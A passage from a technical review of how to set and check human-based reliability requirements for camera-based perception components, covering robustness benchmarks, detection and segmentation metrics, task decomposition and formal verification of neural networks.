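In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found even larger gains when they fine-tuned a stronger model, a large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 distorted photographs. The model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on images rebuilt as mosaics of smaller pictures, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in stickers. Its accuracy on clear photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. But they fine-tuned it only to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify.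 They suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on cues that people wouldn't use, and they advise against training on the benchmark to make a model more robust.

Retraining is another reason to set a minimum accuracy on the original images, because the reliability distance also shrinks if retraining makes the classifier worse on those images.

### Classifiers trained on web images

The 2022 classifiers learned from fairly clean image collections. Newer ones often train on hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how such models handle unfamiliar images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C result among the general-purpose vision models it compares. High scores are still worth having, but it is hard to tell whether a model has learned to cope with damage in general or has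 only seen many blurred images in training.

Whether a component learned to cope with noise by training on noisy pictures may not matter much for a safety requirement, because the engineer only needs it to cope. It does matter for types of image damage that the written requirements don't cover.

Li and colleagues invented six distortions that rarely occur on the web, including the mosaics and stickers, to test 58 models on unfamiliar damage. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, showing them each image for 2.5 seconds and paying bonuses for good scores. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and beat that person by a wide margin when stickers or shapes covered the object. People did better than every model at the strongest level of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

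This result does not necessarily contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that no classifier matches people, because the two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues counted a classifier as matching people only if it did so at every level of damage, and they found the largest gaps for blur. Li and colleagues took the best model for each distortion, used no blur, and included several distortions that hide part of the object. Time pressure is unlikely to explain the models' advantage, because the participants had more than twelve times as long to look as those in the earlier experiment.

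*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* by Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) supports the idea that the answer depends on the type of damage. Their scale uses human accuracy directly instead of Δv. They convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), subtract the average for clear images from the average for distorted ones, and divide by the standard deviation for clear images. If human accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −3.1. Equal scores mean equal difficulty for people, whatever the distortion, which isn't true of Δv. However, every new distortion needs human data before it can be scored.

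On this scale, models usually beat people on clear and nearly clear images, but people often did better under strong low-pass filtering, a form of blur. Blur was also the main weakness in Shen and colleagues' tests, so it deserves particular attention when testing a camera that can lose focus or get water on its lens.

Both recent studies also found that models and people make mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlap only by chance. Scores between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. A classifier can therefore be more accurate on average than people and still fail on a photograph that almost anyone could recognize. The reliability requirements are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

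### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, with 133 kinds and strengths of image alteration. On a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, 64% to 90% of the mild alterations, depending on the model, lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

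The exceptions are hard to predict from how the image looks. Averaged over nine of the models, strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which slightly scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. The worst alterations, such as enlarging the image or bending it elastically, lowered scores by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without images. One model, Molmo2-8B, lost 48.4 points without any image and 33.9 under its worst alteration, so that alteration removed 70% of the benefit of seeing the image.

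These results are a good reason to measure tolerance separately for each transformation. They can't show whether the models would meet a reliability requirement, because the researchers chose the severity levels and did not measure what people tolerate. People would probably tolerate the mild glass blur. Δv isn't suited to elastic bending or other geometric changes.

A model's accuracy on clear images is also a poor predictor of its robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated. It also describes a test of 84 models of the CLIP family in which the design of the image-processing network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. A more accurate model therefore still needs to be checked.

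Like prediction preservation, some other stability tests don't need labeled images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares the lists of numbers that CLIP and DINOv2 models produce for an image before and after an alteration. Engineers can use this comparison even for a model that doesn't output labels. But some shifts in the numbers don't affect any later decision, while even a slight shift can change one, so a requirement would still need to limit the shift based on the final task.

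These studies mostly cover models that anyone can download. Li and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found the distortions in their study challenging for both, but newer versions have long since replaced these models. None of the studies used the thresholds from the car experiment, so their results don't show whether current models meet the original requirements.

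### Photographs of photographs

All of these tests use software to alter the images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests with physical ones, in which a camera photographs an image on a screen or on paper under different conditions. The study used 44 classifiers, most of them CLIP-type models. Under mild conditions, the classifiers misclassified an average of 16.7% of the screen images and 36.0% of the printed images whose originals they had classified correctly.

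Those failure rates are high, but "mild" here means that the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy under that condition, not that people found the images easy. Nobody can say how many of these failures would breach a requirement based on human tolerance until someone shows the new photographs to people.

Wei and colleagues also looked at confidence, which neither requirement covers. Many systems act on a prediction only if the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off. For one classifier under one printing condition, 0.6% of the images went from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one. Another 23.2% were still classified correctly, but with confidence below the cut-off. Those 23.2% would count as successes under both requirements, even though a system with a cut-off would discard them. A requirement for such a system should count only predictions that are confident enough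 to use.

The same study suggests that artificial corruptions can be useful even where they imitate real ones poorly. Wei and colleagues applied 18 artificial corruptions to each original image and ranked the images by the classifier's average confidence in the right answer. The fifth with the lowest confidence contained 67% of the failures on mild screen images and 45% of those on mild printed ones. When the images were ranked by confidence on the original alone, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. A team that can run only a few physical tests could use the ranking based on corruptions to choose them, provided the conditions are not too harsh. Under the most extreme printing conditions, where 96% of the images failed, that ranking was hardly better than chance.

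## Requirements for object detection, segmentation and other tasks

Both reliability requirements apply to any vision task, but in 2022 Hu and colleagues tested them only on classifiers. A car's perception component also has to find each object in a scene, and it may have to trace the object's outline. To write the requirements for a new task, an engineer has to choose four things again:

- a performance measure, which compares the output with the ground truth;
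- a distance between two outputs, which shows how far the component has changed its answer;
- an experiment in which people do the same task; and
- the thresholds t_c and t_p, which come from that experiment.

Hu and colleagues suggest measuring classification by accuracy, detection by average precision and segmentation by intersection over union. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists intersection over union and a form of average precision among the measures already in wide use for detectors.

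### Scoring boxes and outlines

Unlike a label, a box can be slightly wrong, and intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree. It is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right label and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object's box. At that threshold, a box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of its width, which is less than 7 pixels for a pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide.

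An IoU score does not show whether a box misses part of an object or includes extra background. One box might cover only the left half of a pedestrian, while another covers the whole pedestrian and an equal area of empty pavement. Both have an IoU of 0.5, but a car that just clears the first box could still hit the pedestrian.

A program calculates the IoU of two outlines from the pixels inside them. The same error lowers IoU more for small objects. If an outline is one pixel too wide on every side, a pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels gets an IoU of about 0.87 (treating the outline as a rectangle), and one ten times as wide and tall gets about 0.99.

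Once each detection is marked right or wrong, a program can calculate precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found). A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system ignores boxes that score below a cut-off. A higher cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Average precision (AP) combines all the cut-offs into one score, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and a detector draws five boxes, which from most to least confident are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Each correct box adds 1/4 to recall. Precision is 1 at the first correct box, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The pedestrian the detector misses contributes 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0)/4, or about 0.69.

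### Comparing detections before and after a change

To check prediction preservation, a program has to compare two sets of boxes that may differ in number. An engineer could treat the boxes from the original image as ground truth and match each one to a box on the changed image with the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5. If the detector draws four boxes on the original image and five on the frosted one, and three pairs match, a reasonable distance is 1 − (2 × 3)/(4 + 5), or 1/3. This formula gives 0 when every box has a match and 1 when none has.

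Many road images contain no pedestrians, so the engineer also has to decide how to score two empty outputs. They should probably count as a match, but empty images can then inflate the average. Suppose 90 out of 100 images are empty and each of the others shows two pedestrians. A detector that loses one of the two in every such image still scores about 0.97. Excluding images where both outputs are empty would lower its score to 0.67, which better reflects the lost detections.

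For segmentation the distance can be 1 minus the IoU of the old and new outlines.

### Splitting a task into parts

The human experiment is the expensive option, especially for complicated tasks. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits a complex task into simple ones and sets requirements for each. Detection becomes locating objects and then labelling them. Instance segmentation, which gives every object its own outline, adds a third step of outlining the located and labelled objects.

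The split follows the chain rule of probability. The chance of getting both the location and the label right is the chance of getting the location right, multiplied by the chance of getting the label right once the location is right. Precision factors in the same way. Suppose a detector labels 100 boxes "person", 90 of those boxes fit some real object, and 72 of those objects really are people. Then

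precision of detection = 72/100 = 90/100 × 72/90 = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

The first factor is precision for locating and the second is precision for labelling. If 54 of the 72 also have a good enough outline, precision for segmentation has a third factor of 54/72, or 0.75, and equals 0.54.

Recall is instead a fraction of the real objects. Suppose the images contain 120 people, 96 of them have a well-placed box, whatever its label, and 72 of those boxes are labelled "person". Recall is then 96/120 × 72/96, or 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

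The program needs only the detector's outputs and the ground truth, so it can check a network that produces boxes and labels in a single step as well as one that works in two steps.

The formulas in *Metric Decomposition*, part of the project's online supplement, need some care. They give the same fraction for both factors of recall. They also define recall over the detector's boxes, so a pedestrian with no box would not count as missed. Counting over the real people, as in the example above, fixes this and keeps recall equal to the product of its two factors. The printed formula also counts two good boxes on one pedestrian as two correct detections, whereas the usual scoring rules treat the second as an error.

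### Human experiments for each part

The experiments with people follow the same split. *Human Experiment*, also from the supplement, describes three tasks for Mechanical Turk workers: locating objects, labeling objects whose location they already know, and outlining objects after receiving both the box and the label. The results cover artificial frost and changes in brightness.

Each task has its own time limit. That seems fairer than one limit for the whole job, which would partly test how fast people can draw with a mouse.

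Giving people the box may distort their labelling scores, though. A detector's labelling score covers only the objects it locates. If frost completely hides a pedestrian, most detectors will not locate the pedestrian, so the labelling score is unaffected. But a participant given a box around the hidden pedestrian still has to say what is in it, and will often be wrong. If the boxes come from the ground truth, people's labelling scores will therefore fall earlier than they should, and the threshold will be too low.

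Hu and colleagues then estimate t_c and t_p for each part, much as they did for classification. Human performance is now measured by both precision and recall, so *Reliability Requirements* tests each for a significant drop and keeps the smaller of the two thresholds. The experiments don't produce enough answers to test every point on a curve, so the threshold for the whole curve comes from the point with the most human data.

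*Download DecompoVision* describes the group's program, which estimates these thresholds for one kind of object and one transformation at a time, such as people under frost. An engineer who also needs thresholds for bicycles has to collect data on bicycles. The thresholds are values of Δv for the whole image, so they can still miss damage to one distant pedestrian.

### From the parts to the whole

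The main theoretical result in *DecompoVision* is that if a component meets the requirement for every part, it also meets the requirement for the whole task. For example, suppose that on the original images precision is 0.90 for locating and 0.80 for labelling, and that neither is lower on the changed images. Both factors are positive, so their product, which is 0.72 on the originals, is at least 0.72 on the changed images. The same argument works for recall, for three factors, and for prediction preservation, where the scores under minimal change replace the scores on the originals.

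The whole task takes the smallest threshold because the inequalities can only be multiplied if they describe the same images. If people can locate pedestrians up to a Δv of 0.9 but start to mislabel them at 0.7, detection as a whole has a threshold of 0.7. Beyond that point people do the whole task worse, even if they can still locate the pedestrians.

A pass for locating up to 0.9 doesn't guarantee a pass up to 0.7, because both are averages and good results between 0.7 and 0.9 could offset bad ones below 0.7. The method therefore also checks each part at every smaller threshold that another part has. In this example, the detector must preserve its locating scores over both ranges.

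Between 0.7 and 0.9, the requirement for the whole task no longer applies, but the detector still has to locate objects as well as before. This is sensible for a car, because a driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian or a post should still avoid it.

The theorem assumes that neither part loses anything. An engineer who allows a small loss in each part has to account for their combined effect. If locating may drop from 0.90 to 0.89 and labelling from 0.80 to 0.79, the product can drop from 0.72 to about 0.703. Margins of one percentage point in each part can therefore produce a loss of about 1.7 points in the whole task, so the engineer should set them with the whole task in mind.

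If each part of the task is tested at 95% confidence, passing every test gives 95% confidence in the whole task. This is because a detector that falls short on the whole task must fall short on at least one part, and the test for that part would pass it at most 5% of the time. However, a good detector is more likely to be rejected, because it has several chances to fail.

### From precision and recall to average precision

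The theorem is most secure for precision and recall at a single cut-off. Engineers usually want a conclusion about AP, which the supplement reaches by assuming that AP rises with the precision-recall curve. Whether this assumption holds depends on what a tester checks and how the program calculates the area under the curve.

If neither precision nor recall falls at any cut-off, no point on the curve moves down or to the left. Many programs smooth the curve before measuring the area under it, by giving each level of recall the best precision achieved at that level or higher. With this smoothing, AP can't fall, because the best precision at each level of recall can't fall.

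Without the smoothing, AP can fall even when precision and recall have not fallen at any cut-off. Suppose a detector with only two distinct confidence scores is tested on 100 pedestrians. At the strict cut-off it draws 20 boxes, 10 of them correct, and at the lenient one it draws 100 boxes, 90 of them correct. Adding up the area in steps gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77. Suppose that after a change in brightness, it draws 30 boxes at the strict cut-off, 20 of them correct, and its results at the lenient one are unchanged. Precision and recall have both improved at the strict cut-off, but the area has fallen to 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.763. With smoothing, the score is 0.81 in both cases. A requirement that uses AP should therefore state the formula used to calculate it.

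A more practical problem is checking too few cut-offs. Suppose a detector has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 at its normal cut-off, with or without frost. At a lower cut-off, precision is 0.7 in both conditions, but frost reduces recall from 0.8 to 0.7. A test at the normal cut-off would show no loss, even though AP falls from 0.68 to 0.61. The human thresholds have a similar limitation, since they come from the single best-sampled point on the curve. Nobody has measured whether people's performance starts to drop earlier at other points.

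The tester also has to compare the parts at each cut-off before calculating the area, because the overall AP can fall even when the separate AP for each part does not. Suppose precision for locating is 0.9 over the first half of the recall range and 0.7 over the second, and precision for labelling is the same. The products are 0.81 and 0.49, which average 0.65. If frost swaps the two labelling scores, their average is still 0.8, but both products become 0.63, so the overall AP falls from 0.65 to 0.63.

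AP can also stay the same while the detector gets worse for its actual use. If frost lowers every confidence score by 0.1, the order of the boxes doesn't change and neither does AP. But a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 now ignores a pedestrian whose score has fallen from 0.55 to 0.45. For a system with a fixed cut-off, precision and recall at that cut-off are probably the better basis for a requirement, and the theorem needs the fewest extra assumptions for them.

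Researchers usually evaluate multi-class detectors by mean average precision (mAP), the average of the AP scores for all classes. A second theorem in the supplement extends the result to mAP, provided that every class meets its own requirement. Checking only the mean would be much weaker, because with 20 classes, AP for people could fall by 0.19 without changing mAP if AP for each of the other 19 classes rose by 0.01.

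### When the whole passes and a part fails

A model can meet the requirement for the whole task even if one part fails its own, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if precision rises from 0.90 to 0.95 for locating objects and falls from 0.80 to 0.78 for labelling them, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.741, so detection passes although labelling got worse.

Failing one part of the requirement doesn't always indicate a fault. Suppose a detector locates 80 out of 100 pedestrians in dim images and labels 76 of them correctly, which is 95%. In brighter versions of the images, it locates 90 and labels 84 correctly, or about 93%. The detector finds and correctly labels eight more people, but it fails the labelling requirement. The ten additional pedestrians were probably the hard ones, and they count towards the labelling score only because the detector located them. The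 reverse can happen in frost, where a detector that stops finding distant pedestrians labels only the easy ones, so its labelling score may go up.

So when there is a drop in a later part, engineers should check the earlier parts before retraining the network. Used this way, the split does help them find faults, which is one of its purposes listed on the project's website, *Decompovision*.

*Why Object Detectors Fail* (2022) describes other ways to sort the errors. One existing tool, TIDE, uses only the detector's outputs. It sorts missed objects by whether the nearest prediction had the wrong label, the wrong location or both, or whether there was no prediction at all. The paper's own method uses the detector's intermediate results, for example to determine whether the detector never proposed a box in the right area or proposed one and then classified it as background. This takes access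 to the network's internals, which the requirements don't need, but it gives an engineer a better idea of what to repair.

### Tests of detectors and segmentation models

Hu and colleagues tested 13 widely used detectors, along with segmentation models, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. By default, their program draws 50 batches of 200 images, the same total of 10,000 as in the earlier ResNet50 test. Their clearest example is a pair of detectors with the same AP for finding people:

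| | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| AP for people | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Locating requirement | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Labelling requirement | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The last two rows show how far each detector satisfies the requirement, from 0 to 1. These scores are not precisions, so their product is not 0.39. R101-DC5-3x is slightly better at locating objects, and R101-C4-3x is clearly better at labelling them.

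Hu and colleagues suggest using such scores to choose a model for a particular application. A system that brakes for any obstacle would depend mostly on locating, while one that predicts how a pedestrian will move also needs the right label. But a requirement score measures how well a detector holds up when the images change, so a detector that locates few people even in unchanged images could still score well. The engineer would also have to check precision and recall for each part. The example shows that AP can hide a difference between the parts, but it covers only two detectors and gives no error margins, so it is little evidence of how common such differences are.

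Splitting the task also saves experiment time with participants, except for a group that only needs detection. Hu and colleagues put the saving at up to 33%, because a group that has already measured people on locating and labelling can reuse the results for segmentation. Without reuse, it would measure locating and labelling twice and outlining once. The saving is exactly a third if outlining takes as long as locating and labelling together, which seems plausible for work with a mouse.

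The split also reduces computer time for models such as Mask R-CNN, which first detect objects and then outline them. Checking detection took about 511 seconds with or without the split. Checking segmentation took 692 seconds from scratch but about 181 when the program reused the detection results, which reduced the total for both tasks from roughly 1,200 seconds to 690.

Most later work on detectors has taken other approaches. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares models under deliberate attacks and common corruptions, but does not measure how much corruption people tolerate. Shen and colleagues measured human performance over the whole range of visual change, but only for recognising objects, so there are no such human performance curves for drawing boxes or outlines.

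*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) is closer to prediction preservation because it also works without labels. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes for one object and then discards most of them. The method estimates the detector's accuracy by comparing the positions and confidence scores of the boxes before and after this step. It was developed with images corrupted at several strengths. An engineer could use such an estimate alongside a stability check, since a detector that misses the same pedestrian every time would pass the stability check.

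### Both requirements for four tasks

The table gives both requirements for the three main tasks and for a fourth task with a numerical output, estimating an aircraft's sideways distance from the centre of a runway.

| Task | Correctness preservation | Prediction preservation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cars under frost | Accuracy at Δv ≤ 0.84 is no lower than on the originals | Share of labels kept at Δv ≤ 0.91 is no lower than under minimal change | Tried with people and classifiers |
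| Detecting people under frost | Precision and recall at Δv ≤ t_c are no lower than on the originals | Agreement with the original boxes at Δv ≤ t_p is no lower than under minimal change | Tried with people and detectors, though the distance suggested above is a proposal |
| Outlining people under frost | As for detection, with overlap of outlines instead of boxes | Agreement with the original outlines at Δv ≤ t_p is no lower than under minimal change | Tried with people and segmentation models, with the same reservation |
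| Estimating runway position in haze | Average error at Δv ≤ t_c is no higher than on the originals | Average shift in the estimate at Δv ≤ t_p is no higher than under minimal change | Proposal only |

The inequality is reversed in the last row because a smaller error is better. If the average error is 1.2 metres on clear images, it may be at most 1.2 metres in haze. If the estimate shifts by 0.3 metres on average under the faintest haze, it may shift by at most 0.3 metres on average over the whole tolerated range.

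Average error alone is a poor safety measure. Ninety-nine errors of 1 metre and one of 21 metres also average 1.2 metres, but the 21-metre error could put the aircraft off the runway. A better measure might be the share of images on which the estimate is within, say, 2 metres of the true position. Each estimate is then either right or wrong, so the same statistical test can find the human threshold. This measure also makes the task divisible, because the share of usable estimates is the share of images in which the component finds the runway multiplied by the share of those in which its estimate is within 2 metres. The theorem applies to that product.

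The experiment with people would be harder to design. Pilots can land by sight, but they may not be able to state their distance from the centreline in metres after seeing a photograph. It would make more sense to have them mark the runway's edges on the image and use a program to calculate the position from the marks.

Hu and colleagues list further tasks that could be split in the same way, including predicting where a road user will go and finding the object that a phrase describes. The method doesn't cover tasks or measures that can't be written as a sequence of parts. Hu's selected *Publications* through 2025 include no later paper on requirements for detection or segmentation, and none that applies the approach to medical imaging, lidar, rail or aviation.

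Those fields would need different amounts of new work. A requirement for outlining tumours could still use IoU, but it would need radiologists as participants and transformations that imitate scanner faults. A requirement for a train's camera could reuse the detection measures, but its thresholds would have to come from railway images with small, distant obstacles. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is the hardest case. It produces a cloud of points in space, so Δv doesn't apply, and people have no everyday experience of recognising pedestrians in such data to use as the standard.

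## Mathematical proof that a requirement holds

A sampling test estimates how often a component keeps its labels over many images and settings. If a tester brightens one photograph by 1,000 randomly chosen amounts and the label never changes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the amounts in the range would change it, but a few still might. Formal verification aims to prove that no amount in the range would change the label, usually for one image at a time.

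### The property for one image

Let x be an image, f the component and T the transformation, and let C be a set of parameter settings, such as every brightness change in a range. The property is

f(T(x, c)) = f(x) for every c in C.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly more general version for image classifiers. For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, it allows a small difference t between the two outputs, so the condition becomes |f(T(x, c)) − f(x)| ≤ t.

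The property is prediction preservation for a single image, with no label changes allowed. If C contains every setting that keeps the visual change within t_p and the property holds, the label is the same in every pair, so the similarity score s is 1 however common each setting is. Prediction preservation only requires s to be at least as high as it is under minimal change, and no score can exceed 1, so the component passes. A component can also pass without having the property, for example if it keeps 98% of its labels under minimal change and changes 2% of them over the whole range.

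As with prediction preservation in general, the preserved label may be wrong. But if the original label is correct and the transformation does not change the true label, the proof also shows that the component stays correct on that image.

### From one image to unseen images

A proof about one photograph doesn't cover other photographs. Requiring the property for every possible image, which Pei and colleagues call global safety, would cover them all, but it can be too strict. Suppose the transformation may shift each pixel value by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale. Then 255 steps could turn a picture of a car into a picture of an empty road. If no step may change the label, the classifier must give both pictures the same label, which makes it useless.

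A claim about unseen images needs statistics as well as proof. The engineer draws images at random from the operating conditions and tries to prove the property for each. If the verifier succeeds on all 598 images drawn, the engineer can be 95% confident that the property holds for at least 99.5% of such images. If so, the component keeps at least 99.5% of its labels on average, whatever the mix of parameter settings. This guarantee is stronger than that of an ordinary sampling test, which depends on how the tester samples the settings, but it still depends on how the engineer samples the images.

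### Trying every version of an image

Pei and colleagues proved these properties by brute force. Digital images store pixel values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, so even a continuous range of brightness, contrast or rotation settings produces a finite number of different images. Their program, VeriVis, finds the settings that produce distinct images and runs the network on every one of those images. Adding a constant between −100 and 100 to every pixel gives 200 versions of an image. Multiplying the contrast by a factor between 0.5 and 2 gives 32,512, and rotating an image of 224 by 224 pixels by up to 2 degrees either way gives 95,496.

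The method needs no access to the network's internals, so Pei and colleagues could run it on five commercial image-recognition services as well as six classifiers and four steering networks. It found violations in all 15.

VeriVis reportedly verified about 31.7% of images on average. That figure matches the average for four transformations on one classifier, MobileNet, which labels 70.7% of the original images correctly. Each of these transformations produces only three or four versions of an image (a picture can be reflected in three ways, for example), so the proofs were very short. Rotation, however, produces 95,496 versions of each photograph. MobileNet needed 45 milliseconds per image, so running all of these versions one after another would take about 72 minutes.

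Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which brightness settings changed the label, so a harmful setting could easily lie between two harmless samples and go untested.

Brute force stops working when pixels can vary independently. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 256^784 possible versions.

### Bounding the pixels and the scores

Most verifiers avoid listing the images. They

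1. find a lower and an upper bound for each pixel over the whole range of settings;
2. calculate, layer by layer, what range of values each unit of the network can produce from those pixels; and
3. check that the lowest possible score for the original label is still above the highest possible score for every other label.

If the last check succeeds, no setting in the range can change the label. If it fails, the property may still be true, because the bounds may include combinations of values that never occur together.

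Suppose a tiny classifier answers "car" whenever its first pixel is brighter than its second. The pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, and the transformation adds the same amount, from 0 to 0.3, to both. The first pixel is always brighter by 0.2, so the answer can't change. But bounding each pixel separately gives ranges of 0.6 to 0.9 for the first and 0.4 to 0.7 for the second. These ranges allow a first pixel of 0.6 with a second of 0.7, so the proof fails.

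Either of two changes fixes this. The first is to write the bounds as 0.6 + c and 0.4 + c, so that c cancels and leaves a difference of 0.2. The second is to split the range of c into three parts. For c between 0 and 0.1, the first pixel is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.1. The other two parts leave the same gap.

The most common unit in real networks, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. When the bounds on the input include both positive and negative values, the verifier can treat the two cases separately, which is exact, or cover both with one looser bound. Treating them separately can produce about a million combinations with 20 such units. The leading verifiers use branch and bound, which starts with loose bounds and splits into separate cases only where the proof fails. Each attempt ends with a proof, a counterexample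 or no answer in the time allowed.

### Changes of camera viewpoint

Changes of viewpoint are a good case for proof, because geometry gives an exact formula for them and Δv doesn't suit them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, May 2026), from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, presents a method for scenes that are mostly flat, such as road markings, traffic signs and runways. The method uses the fact that two photographs of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that maps each point in one to a point in the other.

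For a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, their formula for the horizontal position simplifies to

u₀ = F tan(ψ + arctan(u/F)).

Here u is a pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the new view, u₀ is the matching distance in the original, and F is the focal length in pixels. If F is 100, a turn of 5 degrees shifts the match by 8.7 pixels at the centre and 10.5 at u = 40, so sliding the whole picture sideways would not reproduce the turn.

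As the camera turns, each pixel's brightness follows a curve, which may go from black to white and back to grey. Durand and colleagues sample the curve and fit straight lines just below and above it. The curve could still cross a line between two samples, so they use a limit on its steepness to calculate how far past the line it could go, then move the line outwards by that distance. The whole curve is then guaranteed to lie between the lines, and a verifier called VENUS propagates these bounds through the network. For in-plane rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10 images, the method found bounds in 99 seconds, compared with 910 seconds for an earlier method.

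They then tried 100 images from each of three datasets, using networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs. The figures are percentages of images for which the network was right and VENUS proved that its label couldn't change:

| Camera movement | Range | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
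| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement probably did best because, under the paper's assumptions, they only rotate or slant the picture, and training often includes such changes. The share of images with a proof falls quickly as the range widens. For digits under yaw, it fell from 76% at 1 degree to 41% at 4 degrees and zero at 10. Proving the property for 76 of 100 images at 1 degree gives 95% confidence only that at least about 68% of similar digit images have it.

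On a laptop, finding the bounds took an average of 42 seconds for digits, 31 minutes for CIFAR-10 and about 5 minutes for traffic signs. The verifier then took 8 seconds, 41 seconds and 89 minutes, respectively.

Durand and colleagues read the low shares as a sign that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera movement. That may be right, but a proof attempt can fail even when the camera movement would never change the network's label. On traffic signs, 178 attempts ran out of time, about 30% if the count covers all six movements. The bounds also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. Showing a real failure requires finding a particular angle or position at which the label changes.

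The paper's practical example is a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. VENUS proved the classifier's answer stable for 16% of test images when the camera could move by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate by up to 1 degree. An aircraft on approach covers 10 centimetres in well under a hundredth of a second, so these ranges are far too small for this use. The developers had not trained the classifier for robustness, and doing so might raise both percentages.

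The flat-scene assumption rules out pedestrians when the camera changes position, because nearer objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them. The assumption matters less when the camera only rotates, since the formula for pure rotation holds for scenes of any shape. Even then, a strip of scene that the original image doesn't show comes into view at the edge, and the method normally fills it with black. Replacing the black with a mirror image of the nearby scene raised the share for CIFAR-10 from 34% to 42% for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, but left the traffic-sign results unchanged.

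### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition compared 13 verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results, and these are the ones closest to vehicle perception:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Change to the image | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel, up to all pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
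| Classifying CIFAR-10 with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 of the scale for each value | 200 of 200 proved by one program, 123 by the next |
| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5–7.4 million | For example, 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 of 100 proved |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Offsets of 1 to 15 for each value | None of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples |

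The VGG-16 result shows that size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. The kind of network and the width of the range matter too. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The result of 200 out of 200 also calls for caution because ACT, the program that produced it, gave ten incorrect results on other tasks. This benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, since it leaves out most cases with known counterexamples.

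Detection and segmentation are harder to judge. The competition included a simplified YOLO detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and the best program proved 66 of 72 cases. But the property required only that at least one box still detect the same object, which is much weaker than preserving every detection. For segmentation, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that formal methods either don't scale to large networks and high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful.

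Special training makes proofs easier but can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 83.5% of images correctly. For 66.0% of images, a verifier can prove that the label stays correct when each input value shifts by up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for shifts of up to 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

Verifiers also have bugs. One well-placed entrant, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers ultimately want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check. Such proofs would be better for a safety case than a verifier's competition record.

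### Ranges as wide as people tolerate

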